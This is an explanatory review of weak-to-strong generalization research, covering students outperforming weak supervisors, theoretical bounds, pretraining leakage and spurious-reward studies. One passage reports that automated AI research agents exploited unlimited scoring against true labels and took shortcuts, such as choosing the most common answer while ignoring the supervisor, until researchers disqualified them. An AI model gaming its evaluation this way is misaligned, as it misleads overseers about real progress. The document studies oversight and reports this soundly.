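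These are averages over very different tasks, so the breakdown is approximate. It also covers only students that were a few times larger than their supervisors and trained with a method meant to reduce copying. In the original experiment, students with much weaker supervisors and ordinary training may have copied far more.

Copying a supervisor can also help. On items that the supervisor got right and the control got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor must have passed on knowledge the larger model lacked, which is probably part of the explanation. But two copies of a model trained on the same true labels from different random starts will also disagree on some items, so a student could differ from the control by chance. A second control would show how often this happens, and how many of the repeated mistakes (28.1%) are also due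 to chance.

Students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The −0.35 figure is fairer because a student with a much less accurate supervisor tends to differ from it in its mistakes and also to have a different amount to gain. The mathematical analysis in *Accuracy Is Not Value* likewise finds that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another.

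### Would human mistakes be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues warn that the supervisor's errors may have been unusually easy for their students to avoid. A large language model learns from human writing, which includes people's misconceptions, hasty judgements and excuses. That training does much less to teach it how a particular small model misjudges science questions. If a future model is trained on human labels, a rule such as "say what a person would say" may already be prominent, or *salient*, in it, a problem Burns and colleagues call *imitation saliency*.

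EleutherAI describes the competition between the two rules in terms of prior probability. The supervisor's rule predicts the labels better, so training on them favours it, but the student's prior may strongly favour the true rule. The strength of this prior can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the initial probability of the supervisor's rule.

Suppose each of the supervisor's mistaken labels has a 90% probability under the supervisor's rule and 10% under the true rule. Each mistaken label then favours the supervisor's rule by a factor of nine, or about 3.2 bits. If the supervisor is a small model whose habits of error take 10,000 more bits to describe than the concept does, its rule becomes the better explanation after about 3,200 mistaken labels. If the supervisor is a hurried human reviewer, a student that already predicts people well might need only 100 extra bits to describe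 the reviewer, and 32 mistaken labels would be enough.

These numbers are invented, and a network trained in small steps does not perform this calculation. But they illustrate how a student could avoid copying a small model's errors but still copy a person's, even if both supervisors were equally accurate.

A model that can predict human errors well might also be able to correct for them. It could detect that a reviewer passed a proof because the page looked tidy, and separately assess whether the mathematics is right. But ordinary training on the reviewer's labels rewards the model for predicting the reviewer's mark, even when that mark is wrong. Developers would need another way to get the model's own assessment.

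The DeBERTa experiment on part-of-speech tags fits the worry about human labels, because the model learned crowd workers' errors much more readily than artificial ones. But the artificial errors were random or depended only on the class, so the study did not compare human errors with a smaller model's. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results are similar when pupils aged about eight or nine supervise a strong model. For a fair comparison, the pupils and a small model would have to label the same items with similar accuracy, because less accurate labels could do more damage for reasons unrelated to saliency.

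### Which findings have held up?

The finding that students usually beat their supervisors has held up on newer open models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (8 billion). The students ranked examples more accurately than their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. Goel and colleagues also found that students beat their supervisors on average. Both studies used tasks from the original collection, so they are better evidence that the finding holds for other models than that it extends to new tasks.

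*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also supports the warning about learning too much from the supervisor. It concludes from theory and experiments with language models that developers should avoid training the strong model for so long that it overfits to the weak labels.

The benefit of the confidence loss is less certain. EleutherAI found that it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave only weak evidence of a typical improvement (*p* = 0.135 and *p* = 0.079). If the confidence loss were equally likely to help or harm, it would help on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests also account for the size of each change, so their weaker results suggest that the gains were mostly small and some of the declines were larger. This is consistent with the original result, because Burns and colleagues found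 little benefit for models of about this size. The jump to nearly 0.8 was for the largest GPT-4 model, and EleutherAI's experiment could not test it.

EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. In another test, it removed the 10% of labels that most strongly contradicted a simple classifier fitted to the student's activations. Neither method helped consistently. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a related remedy for supervisors that rely on misleading features, such as the background of a photograph. The student first trains on the supervisor's labels, then trains again on only the examples it is most confident about. As with the confidence loss, this should help only if the student's confidence is a better guide to the truth than the supervisor's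 labels are.

Preferences between chatbot replies have remained difficult for standard methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen3-4B on chat preferences, mathematics and coding. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the preference data, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The original result was similarly modest, although the 2026 tests also included data from sources not used in training.

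Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, working as automated researchers. In five days the agents raised PGR on the preference data to 0.97. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how the supervisor errs and corrected its labels accordingly. The method used the supervisor's confidence and whether the larger model, before any training, preferred the same reply.

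The correction uses Bayes' rule to combine the untrained student's initial probability with the supervisor's choice. Suppose the student gives reply A a 20% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses A. If, on items of this kind, the supervisor chooses A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, the chance that A is better rises only to 27%, and the corrected label still favours B. If those rates are 95% and 5%, the chance rises to 83%, and the corrected label favours A. A student trained on the corrected labels benefits from a model of the labelling process without having to repeat that process in its answers.

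The 0.97 calls for some caution because the agents could submit predictions without limit and got a score based on the true labels each time. Some agents also used shortcuts. On the mathematics data, one ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each question. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

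Wen and colleagues applied the best method to the two other kinds of task, changing only its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. This method depended heavily on what the larger model could do before training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own preference data. The score improved by half a percentage point, within the margin of error. They suspect they drew out the model's initial preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-word choice between two replies, without letting it reason first. Those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

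## When does theory say a student will correct its supervisor?

Suppose the hurried reviewers mark each handwritten answer out of ten, giving extra marks for tidy pages and confident wording. A typist then copies the answers into plain text for a student model to read. The student learns to reward confident wording, but it can't learn to reward tidiness if tidiness is unrelated to anything in the text. It ends up more accurate than the reviewers because the typist removed one source of their mistakes.

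A model's *representation* is the set of features it computes from an input and uses to produce an answer. Most mathematical accounts of weak-to-strong generalization rely on some version of the idea that a student keeps the supervisor's errors that its own representation can easily express and drops the rest.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem of this kind for models that predict numbers. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The theorem states that

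student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. In the example, tidiness might account for 0.10 of the reviewers' error, which the student drops, and wording for the other 0.20, which it keeps.

The theorem makes no assumption about what kind of errors the supervisor makes, but it makes four about the student:

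- Training minimizes the squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels.
- The student's representation stays fixed, and the functions it can learn form a *convex* set. This means that if the student could learn either of two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. A student that trains only a final linear layer meets this condition.
- One of those functions is exactly the truth.
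- Training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels over all possible inputs, as if the student had unlimited data.

The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two functions' predictions. The functions the student can learn form a region that contains the truth, *T*. The supervisor, *W*, may lie outside this region. The trained student, *S*, is the point in the region nearest to *W*.

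The lines from *S* to *W* and from *S* to *T* must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from *S* towards *T* would bring the student closer to *W*. The step would stay inside the region because the region is convex, so *S* would not have been the nearest point. When the angle is 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives *WT*² = *WS*² + *ST*², and when it is wider, *WT*² is larger than that sum. In both cases, *ST*² is at most *WT*² − *WS*², which is the bound.

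If *W* lies inside the region, the nearest point to it is *W* itself, so the misfit is zero and the student copies the supervisor completely.

### Dropping the assumptions

The misfit is an attractive measure because a researcher can calculate it without cleaner labels. But it predicts an improvement only if the student can express the truth. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example in which the student cannot. Each input has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The table compares two possible truths.

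| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Clean-trained control's error | 1 | 1 |

If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the supervisor uses *v* correctly, so the student loses correct information by dropping it. If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the supervisor gives *v* the wrong sign, so dropping it helps. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data would show whether the student had improved.

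Charikar and colleagues saw a similar reversal in simulations. When they used an eight-layer network to supervise a two-layer one, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its supervisor. The same happened when they cut the data for learning the representations from 20,000 examples to 1,250 and used a two-layer network to supervise an eight-layer one. With so little data, the larger network had learned the poorer representation. They conclude that the quality of a model's representation, rather than its size, should decide whether it counts as strong.

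If the set of functions a student can choose from is not convex, the student can end up further from the truth than its supervisor. Suppose the true value is 0, the supervisor's label is 1, and the student can output only 0 or 1.9. The student picks 1.9 because it is closer to 1, and the squared error rises from 1 to 3.61. But when Charikar and colleagues made the set non-convex by adding a nonlinear step after the final layer, the gain still matched the misfit for all three kinds of step they tried.

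The bound is looser when data is limited or the student can only approximate the truth. One term grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example of the reviewers. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. On one dataset of molecular properties, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, but a squared error cannot be negative. The student's actual error was 1.39.

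The bound also does not apply to the number of wrong yes-or-no verdicts, because models that disagree with the training labels at the same rate can have very different accuracies on clean labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* notes that other researchers have extended the bound to other loss functions. However, a lower loss does not guarantee fewer wrong verdicts.

### Learning a persona from a weaker model

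*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a strong model already contains many *latent concepts*, such as different personas, so training only has to change which concept the model uses. The weak supervisor's labels come from the right concept but are of poor quality.

In their example, the goal is to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate. The supervisor, a smaller model called Falcon 7B, is told to answer as a pirate and is asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answers in pirate speech but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A good student would learn to talk like a pirate without learning the factual error.

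Somerstep and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning makes it hard for a student to correct its supervisor. They model a student that matches each label as closely as it can, subject to a penalty for moving away from its original answers. If the penalty is weak, the student copies the supervisor's mistakes, so its error is about *σ*², the variance of the label noise. If the penalty is strong, its error is about *w*²*δ*², where *w* is the weight the student originally gives the wrong concept and *δ* is the gap between the two concepts' answers. With *σ* = 5, *w* = 0.8 and *δ* = 10, these errors are 25 and 64.

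They conclude that the supervisor's accuracy limits the student's. But their theorem gives only a minimum for the student's error, and that minimum is much lower when the penalty is moderate. If the labels and the student's original answers have equal influence, and the two concepts are far enough apart, the minimum is about a quarter of *σ*², or 6.25 in this example. The theorem therefore does not rule out a student that beats its supervisor.

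In the model, the student also gets one noisy label per prompt and fits each prompt separately, and its error is measured on those same prompts. The student therefore cannot average out random errors across similar examples, which is how the image classifiers became more accurate than their labels.

To get around the limit, Somerstep and colleagues propose *refining* the labels. They put several of Falcon's answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples, ask it a new question, and train on its reply instead of Falcon's. GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate voice from the examples and correctly named Paul Newman. In their mathematical model, the refined student's error falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

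That result assumes label errors have no pattern. If the prompt contained the hurried reviewers' marks, including passes for tidy wrong answers, the concept that best explained those marks might be "what a hurried reviewer would pass". Refining the labels could then also pass tidy wrong answers that the reviewers never marked.

### Labels that are barely better than guessing

A student can also correct its supervisor's errors when it is able to reproduce them. In Wu and Sahai (2025), *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, the student can imitate the supervisor exactly, and it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Although the labels are barely more accurate than coin flips, with enough of them the student becomes almost perfectly accurate on new examples.

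*Benign overfitting* means fitting the errors in the training labels with little loss of accuracy on new examples. In this model, the student has far more features than training examples. A few features are prominent (they vary a lot between examples), and the rest are faint. The true label depends on one of the prominent features. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the labels. This favours prominent features, because a small weight on them has a large effect on the prediction.

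The supervisor's errors follow a pattern, but the student's representation spreads that pattern over a huge number of faint features. The student uses those features to fit the wrong labels, and their effects mostly cancel on a new example. The slight connection between the labels and the truth always involves the same prominent feature, so its effect accumulates as labels are added.

Wu and Sahai calculate the student's accuracy from *λ*, the ratio of the true signal in its output to everything else:

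accuracy = ½ + arctan(*λ*)/π

A ratio *λ* of 0.1 gives about 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. As the problem grows, *λ* approaches infinity if there are enough weak labels, making the student almost perfect. Otherwise it approaches zero, and the student is left guessing. In simulations with a supervisor trained on only 50 clean examples, accuracy changed gradually instead of jumping between these extremes.

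Wu and Sahai expect extra labels to stop helping eventually, because the student will imitate its supervisor once labels greatly outnumber features. They also expect, but have not proved, that it will do so when the supervisor's errors follow a feature that is fairly prominent for the student. A student could therefore ignore a small model's obscure mistakes and still learn that reviewers like confident wording, if confidence is a prominent feature of text for that student.

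Wu and Sahai note that their result conflicts with Somerstep and colleagues' claim that ordinary fine-tuning tends to fail. But Wu and Sahai's student combines evidence from many examples, while Somerstep and colleagues' student handles each prompt alone.

### When the student does worse

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes every advantage the student might have over its supervisor. Both use the same linear model with the same number of weights, and both train until they fit their data exactly. If the student gets at least as many labels as it has weights, it recovers all the supervisor's weights and becomes an exact copy. Any improvement must therefore come from having fewer labels than weights, so that the student recovers only part of what the supervisor learned.

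A student that learns only part of what its supervisor's labels teach can easily do worse than the supervisor. Suppose all the features vary equally, and the student has half as many labels as weights. On average, its error is half the supervisor's error plus half the error of a model that always answers zero. If those errors are 0.30 and 1.00, the student's average error is 0.65. The student does worse than its supervisor because it loses correct information along with the mistakes.

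The student does better when some features vary much more than others. The student then tends to keep what the supervisor learned about the high-variance features and lose more of what the supervisor learned about the low-variance ones, which may be mostly noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of the *i*-th feature be *i*^−*α*, so the variance falls faster when *α* is larger. For large models with *α* between 1 and 2, the student improves on its supervisor whenever its number of labels is a fixed share of its number of weights, however small the share. When *α* is slightly above 2, the share has to exceed a threshold, and with too few labels the student is worse than its supervisor.

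They also studied a student with more features than its supervisor. If labels are its scarcest resource, the student improves only within a limited range of label counts. If features are scarcest, it improves only if it is wide enough, and extra labels then help. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), which found that adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually reduced the student's gain towards zero, even when the student was much more capable. This fits Burns and colleagues' expectation that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

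The length of training can matter in the same way. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse two-layer networks that differ in width. For one kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. *What Makes a Strong Model?* finds that a student trained for fewer steps can beat its supervisor because it stops before learning the noise in the faint features.

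Labels can also leave out something the student needs. If the reviewers never look at diagrams, their marks contain no information about whether a diagram is right. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists both such omissions and copied errors as reasons students fall short. Its method uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which labels are correct, then trains the student on the most trustworthy ones. This can remove bad marks, but it would not by itself teach the student about diagrams.

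### A good supervisor for one student can be a bad one for another

Suppose the company has two teams of reviewers and two possible students. One student sees only the typed text, and the other also sees the original page. Either could learn to mark perfectly from clean labels. The tidiness of the page is unrelated to the text. Team A's errors come mostly from tidiness, and Team B's come mostly from confident wording.

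| | Error from tidiness | Error from wording | Total error | Error of text-only student | Error of student that sees the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Team B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Team B is more accurate and is the better supervisor for the student that sees the page, but Team A is better for the text-only student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives another example, in which two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5 but produce students with errors of 3 and 6. In its simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The supervisors were artificial, so these figures do not show how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice.

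The example also shows that passing the test with one team's labels and one model is no reason to expect the same from another team or model. Measured by the reduction in error, the text-only student has a PGR of 0.83 with Team A's labels but 0.25 with Team B's, and the student that sees the page has a PGR of zero with either team. In each case, the student learned the closest match to its labels that its features allowed. A researcher who tested only the text-only student on Team A's labels might conclude that models learn correctness instead of reviewers' habits, when the result came from a mismatch between that team's errors and that student's features.

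With language models, researchers usually can't list the features behind a supervisor's errors, but they can measure whether two models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues did this by comparing how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 84% of the time instead, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer.

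Students gained more when their initial mistakes differed from the supervisor's, as we would expect if students correct errors that do not fit their own representations. But this is only a correlation, and two models can make similar mistakes for different internal reasons. To test whether the difference causes the gain, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable. Goel and colleagues call this a challenging open problem.

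Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, students may gain less from their supervisors. The comparison does not directly predict how much less, because it matched models by accuracy, and a weak supervisor and a strong student may differ greatly in accuracy.

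### How close are these models to language models?

The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions that usually don't hold when a language model is fine-tuned. The misfit bound assumes a fixed representation, but fine-tuning often changes many layers of the network. Those changes could make the labeller's errors easier to represent, so a student might learn errors that its original representation would have prevented it from learning.

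The results in *Accuracy Is Not Value* cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, and the paper's experiments all use synthetic data. Wu and Sahai assume a linear classifier and features with a bell-shaped distribution. They suggest their analysis could describe fine-tuning if the network's weights barely change, since the network then behaves almost like a linear model. It could also describe a linear classifier fitted to a network's internal activations.

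Charikar and colleagues tested the misfit bound on text. They used a 110-million-parameter language model to score essays by English learners, and a 335-million-parameter model to rate French reviews of public services. In both cases, the gain largely followed the misfit. But they trained only a final linear layer, which kept the representation fixed as the theorem requires, and the models predicted scores instead of writing answers.

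## Did the model get the concept from the noisy labels or from somewhere else?

Most of the students in the theory know nothing about the task before they see the labels, but a language model starts with much more knowledge. Suppose the company trains one on the reviewers' marks, and it matches the mathematician on 89% of answers, while the reviewers match her on 80%. The model may have learned the concept from the marks, or it may already have been able to recognize correct mathematics because its training text included textbooks and worked solutions.

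The engineers may also have passed some of the mathematician's knowledge to the model by using her marks to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. In both cases the 89% is real, but less of it comes from the reviewers' marks than the test suggests.

### Pretraining leakage

Before a language model sees any task labels, its developers *pretrain* it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Burns and colleagues point out that this writing contains a kind of human supervision, because it includes people answering questions like those in the test. They call this problem *pretraining leakage*. One of their language tasks uses simple science questions, and they think similar questions very likely appeared in the pretraining data in some form.

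Burns and colleagues want to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Their student models' pretraining data contained many good human answers, which may have made good answers easy to produce. A future superhuman model's pretraining data might contain no superhuman answers, and the model might have gained its abilities indirectly, for example through trial and error. Burns and colleagues suspect that such abilities would be harder to bring out, so they warn that their results could be too optimistic.

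Leakage can also happen after pretraining. Burns and colleagues gave students extra training on the text of chat replies. People or stronger models had written some of those replies, so the students may have learned from the text itself what a good reply looks like.

Writing new questions can rule out memorized answers but not prior knowledge of the concept, because a model that has read a lot of mathematics may recognize a correct answer even to a new question.

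### Teaching a concept or eliciting it

Labels *teach* a concept if the model acquires it from them, and *elicit* it if the model already has it and the labels only get the model to use it. Burns and colleagues aim for elicitation. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should already have some idea whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge.

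Eliciting a concept the model already has can take far fewer labels than teaching it a new one. Someone who reads Spanish and Portuguese could sort sentences into the two languages after a handful of labelled examples, even if one label was wrong, while someone who reads neither language would need many more.

Suppose a model already has 1,000 concepts that it could apply to an answer, and each is equally likely to be the one the marks record. Identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. If a fraction *r* of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the information in each label is at most

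1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

bits. At 20% noise this is 0.28 bits, so about 36 labels could be enough in principle. Real training is less efficient, but a model that reaches its final accuracy after a hundred marks probably had the concept already. If it is still improving after ten thousand, the marks are more likely to be teaching it something.

Burns and colleagues prompted models with five correctly labelled examples on each of seven language tasks, without fine-tuning them. This worked poorly for most model sizes, but on many of the tasks it was competitive with fine-tuning on true labels for the largest models. Five examples cannot teach much of the knowledge these tasks require, so the largest models presumably had most of it already.

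Students still did worse when the weak supervisor labelled the five examples in the prompt than when the labels were true. Even with the supervisor's labels in the prompt, the largest students did at least as well as students given ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked better than either method.

### What four controls can show

To estimate how much the labels contributed, a researcher can test the model before training, train it on random labels, or train it on deliberately wrong ones. The researcher can also repeat the experiment on a task that is unlikely to appear in the pretraining data. The table gives invented results of the first three controls for two models that both reach 89% when trained on the reviewers' marks.

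| Training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a good prompt | 88% | 55% |
| Random marks | 86% | 50% |
| The reviewers' marks, all reversed | 75% | 11% |
| The reviewers' marks | 89% | 89% |
| The mathematician's marks | 95% | 95% |

Both models have a PGR of 0.6 because PGR measures progress from the supervisor's score, not from the student's own starting score. Model A gained 1 of the 7 points available above its starting score, or 14%, and Model B gained 34 of 40, or 85%.

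Random marks contain no information about correctness, so Model A's 86% must come from what it had already learned. Model B falls to the level of guessing, so it needed the information in the real marks.

Reversed labels are more informative than random ones because, on a yes-or-no task, they sort the answers into the same two groups as the original labels, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Given reversed labels, Model B gives the opposite of its usual verdicts. Model A's verdicts reverse only partly, which suggests that its prior concept of correctness is strong enough to limit the labels' effect.

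Model B's results do not prove that the marks taught it mathematics. It might already have been able to recognise correct answers, and the marks might only have trained it to say "yes" to those rather than, say, to answers that use algebra. The researcher could distinguish these cases by checking how quickly Model B improves as the number of marks grows.

Using a task outside the pretraining data makes it less likely that the model already had the concept. Burns and colleagues tried this with images, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained on images without class labels. These models became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, and leaked labels cannot explain the result because the pretraining data had none. The models may still have learned to group similar images during pretraining, in which case AlexNet's labels mostly supplied names for the groups.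 Burns and colleagues regard the experiment as evidence that weak labels can elicit abilities that were never demonstrated in a model's training data.

### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising results from such controls come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, a model writes several answers to a mathematics question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The reward serves as a label, so researchers can corrupt it in the same ways.

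In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
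| Chance alone, with a 50% probability for every answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from what the model could already do or from how the researchers measured it. If they had compared only the model's starting score with its score after training on true rewards, the whole 29.1-point gain would have seemed to come from those rewards.

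The gain from rewarding wrong answers is less puzzling. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the model's most common wrong answers are close to the correct ones, so rewarding them still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. The model also has to finish its working and state an answer to get any reward. Deliberately wrong labels are therefore a useful control only if the researcher knows what information remains in them.

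Part of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it had to predict the output without running it. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

To check whether the habit caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers rewarded correctly formatted answers only if they contained no code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen. But rewards for wrong answers gave the same gain on MATH-500 even without code, so other habits must also have contributed.

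### How a random reward can strengthen a habit

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. If the rewards are random, an answer's reward is as likely to be above the average as below it, so the increases and decreases in the answer's probability should cancel out.

They do not quite cancel because of *clipping*, a limit on how far one round of training can change the probability of each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, rewards cannot raise it further, but penalties can still lower it. The reverse is true once it has fallen by more than 20%.

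Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token that starts with a probability of 85%. The upward correction begins at 68%, but the downward correction would begin at 102%, which is impossible. Very likely tokens therefore get only the upward correction, which makes the model even more likely to produce them. A token that starts at 50% can be corrected in both directions, because its limits are 40% and 60%.

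When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and results varied widely between runs. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they present clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards and add that such gains do not necessarily reflect a real improvement in ability.

The habit also has to be one that improves accuracy. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly left the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models unchanged or reduced it. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards were clearly better on the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, which are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

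### Better habits or memorized answers?

Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause was *contamination*, meaning that the test problems and their solutions were in the pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a more recent set of problems, Qwen completed none correctly and answered only 2%. They also found similar memorization in the newer Qwen3 models.

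Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, so Qwen could not have seen the problems before. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers gave unstable results with small gains at best, and reversing the rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability. The researchers conclude from these results that strong mathematical ability alone does not explain the MATH-500 gains.

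This is good evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, but it does not show that memory produced the whole gain. The new problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring exact calculation with many decimals, so a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. The true reward also gave partial credit for near misses, unlike a right-or-wrong reward. New problems of the same kind as MATH-500 would make a fairer comparison, and the small gains on AIME 2025 suggest that much of the effect would disappear on them.

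*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memory, and traces them to particular layers of the network. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Switching to a better method would produce the same change, so this rule cannot distinguish memorized answers from answers reached by a better method.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that contamination does not fully explain the gains, because they found similar ones in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They also dispute that clipping provides a useful learning signal. They say it makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, which does not always help. They note that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had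 evaluated the models.

The cause is therefore still in dispute, but none of these explanations involves a model learning mathematics from random rewards. Researchers should run the random-label control on the same model and test as the main experiment, because a control that fails on Llama is little evidence of what Qwen already knew.

### The score before training depends on the prompt

Part of the dispute is about how well Qwen scored before training. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored much lower with its official chat template, the standard text that developers wrap around a question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it could score without the template.

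*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, describes a prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt. Shao and colleagues had already found that even placeholder text unrelated to the question could raise the score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt, since prompting requires no training.

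The same problem can affect a test with noisy labels. A model may score 60% with one prompt and 85% with another, so a student that reaches 88% has gained either 28 points or 3, depending on which prompt was used for the starting score. Before measuring that score, the company should look for a good prompt without using the mathematician's test marks.

### Random labels for a reward model

Random labels had a very different effect on a reward model in Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Binary Preferences*. The researchers replaced the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a new one that scores replies. They trained the model on human comparisons between replies, rated on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In some versions of the data, they replaced a share of the ratings with random ones. Both tests in the table measure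 how often the model prefers the better reply, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Share of ratings replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The contrast with Qwen most likely comes from the reward model's new final layer. Qwen could already write answers to mathematics questions, and random rewards left that ability in place. The new layer's scores initially had no connection to the quality of a reply, and training on random ratings could not create one.

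The informative ratings were therefore essential, but they may only have connected the model's existing knowledge to the score. When only a quarter of the ratings were informative, the model still reached 72.2% on RewardBench. This result could come from averaging over many noisy ratings or from eliciting a concept the model already had.

Afsharrad and colleagues' results also show why one random-label run may not be enough. The model trained entirely on random ratings scored 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 44.1% on its hard chat questions. Training on random labels can give a model an accidental preference, perhaps for longer replies. If the better replies in one category happen to be longer, a model that prefers longer replies will score above 50% there without having learned anything about quality. Repeating the control with new random labels would show how much scores vary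 by chance.

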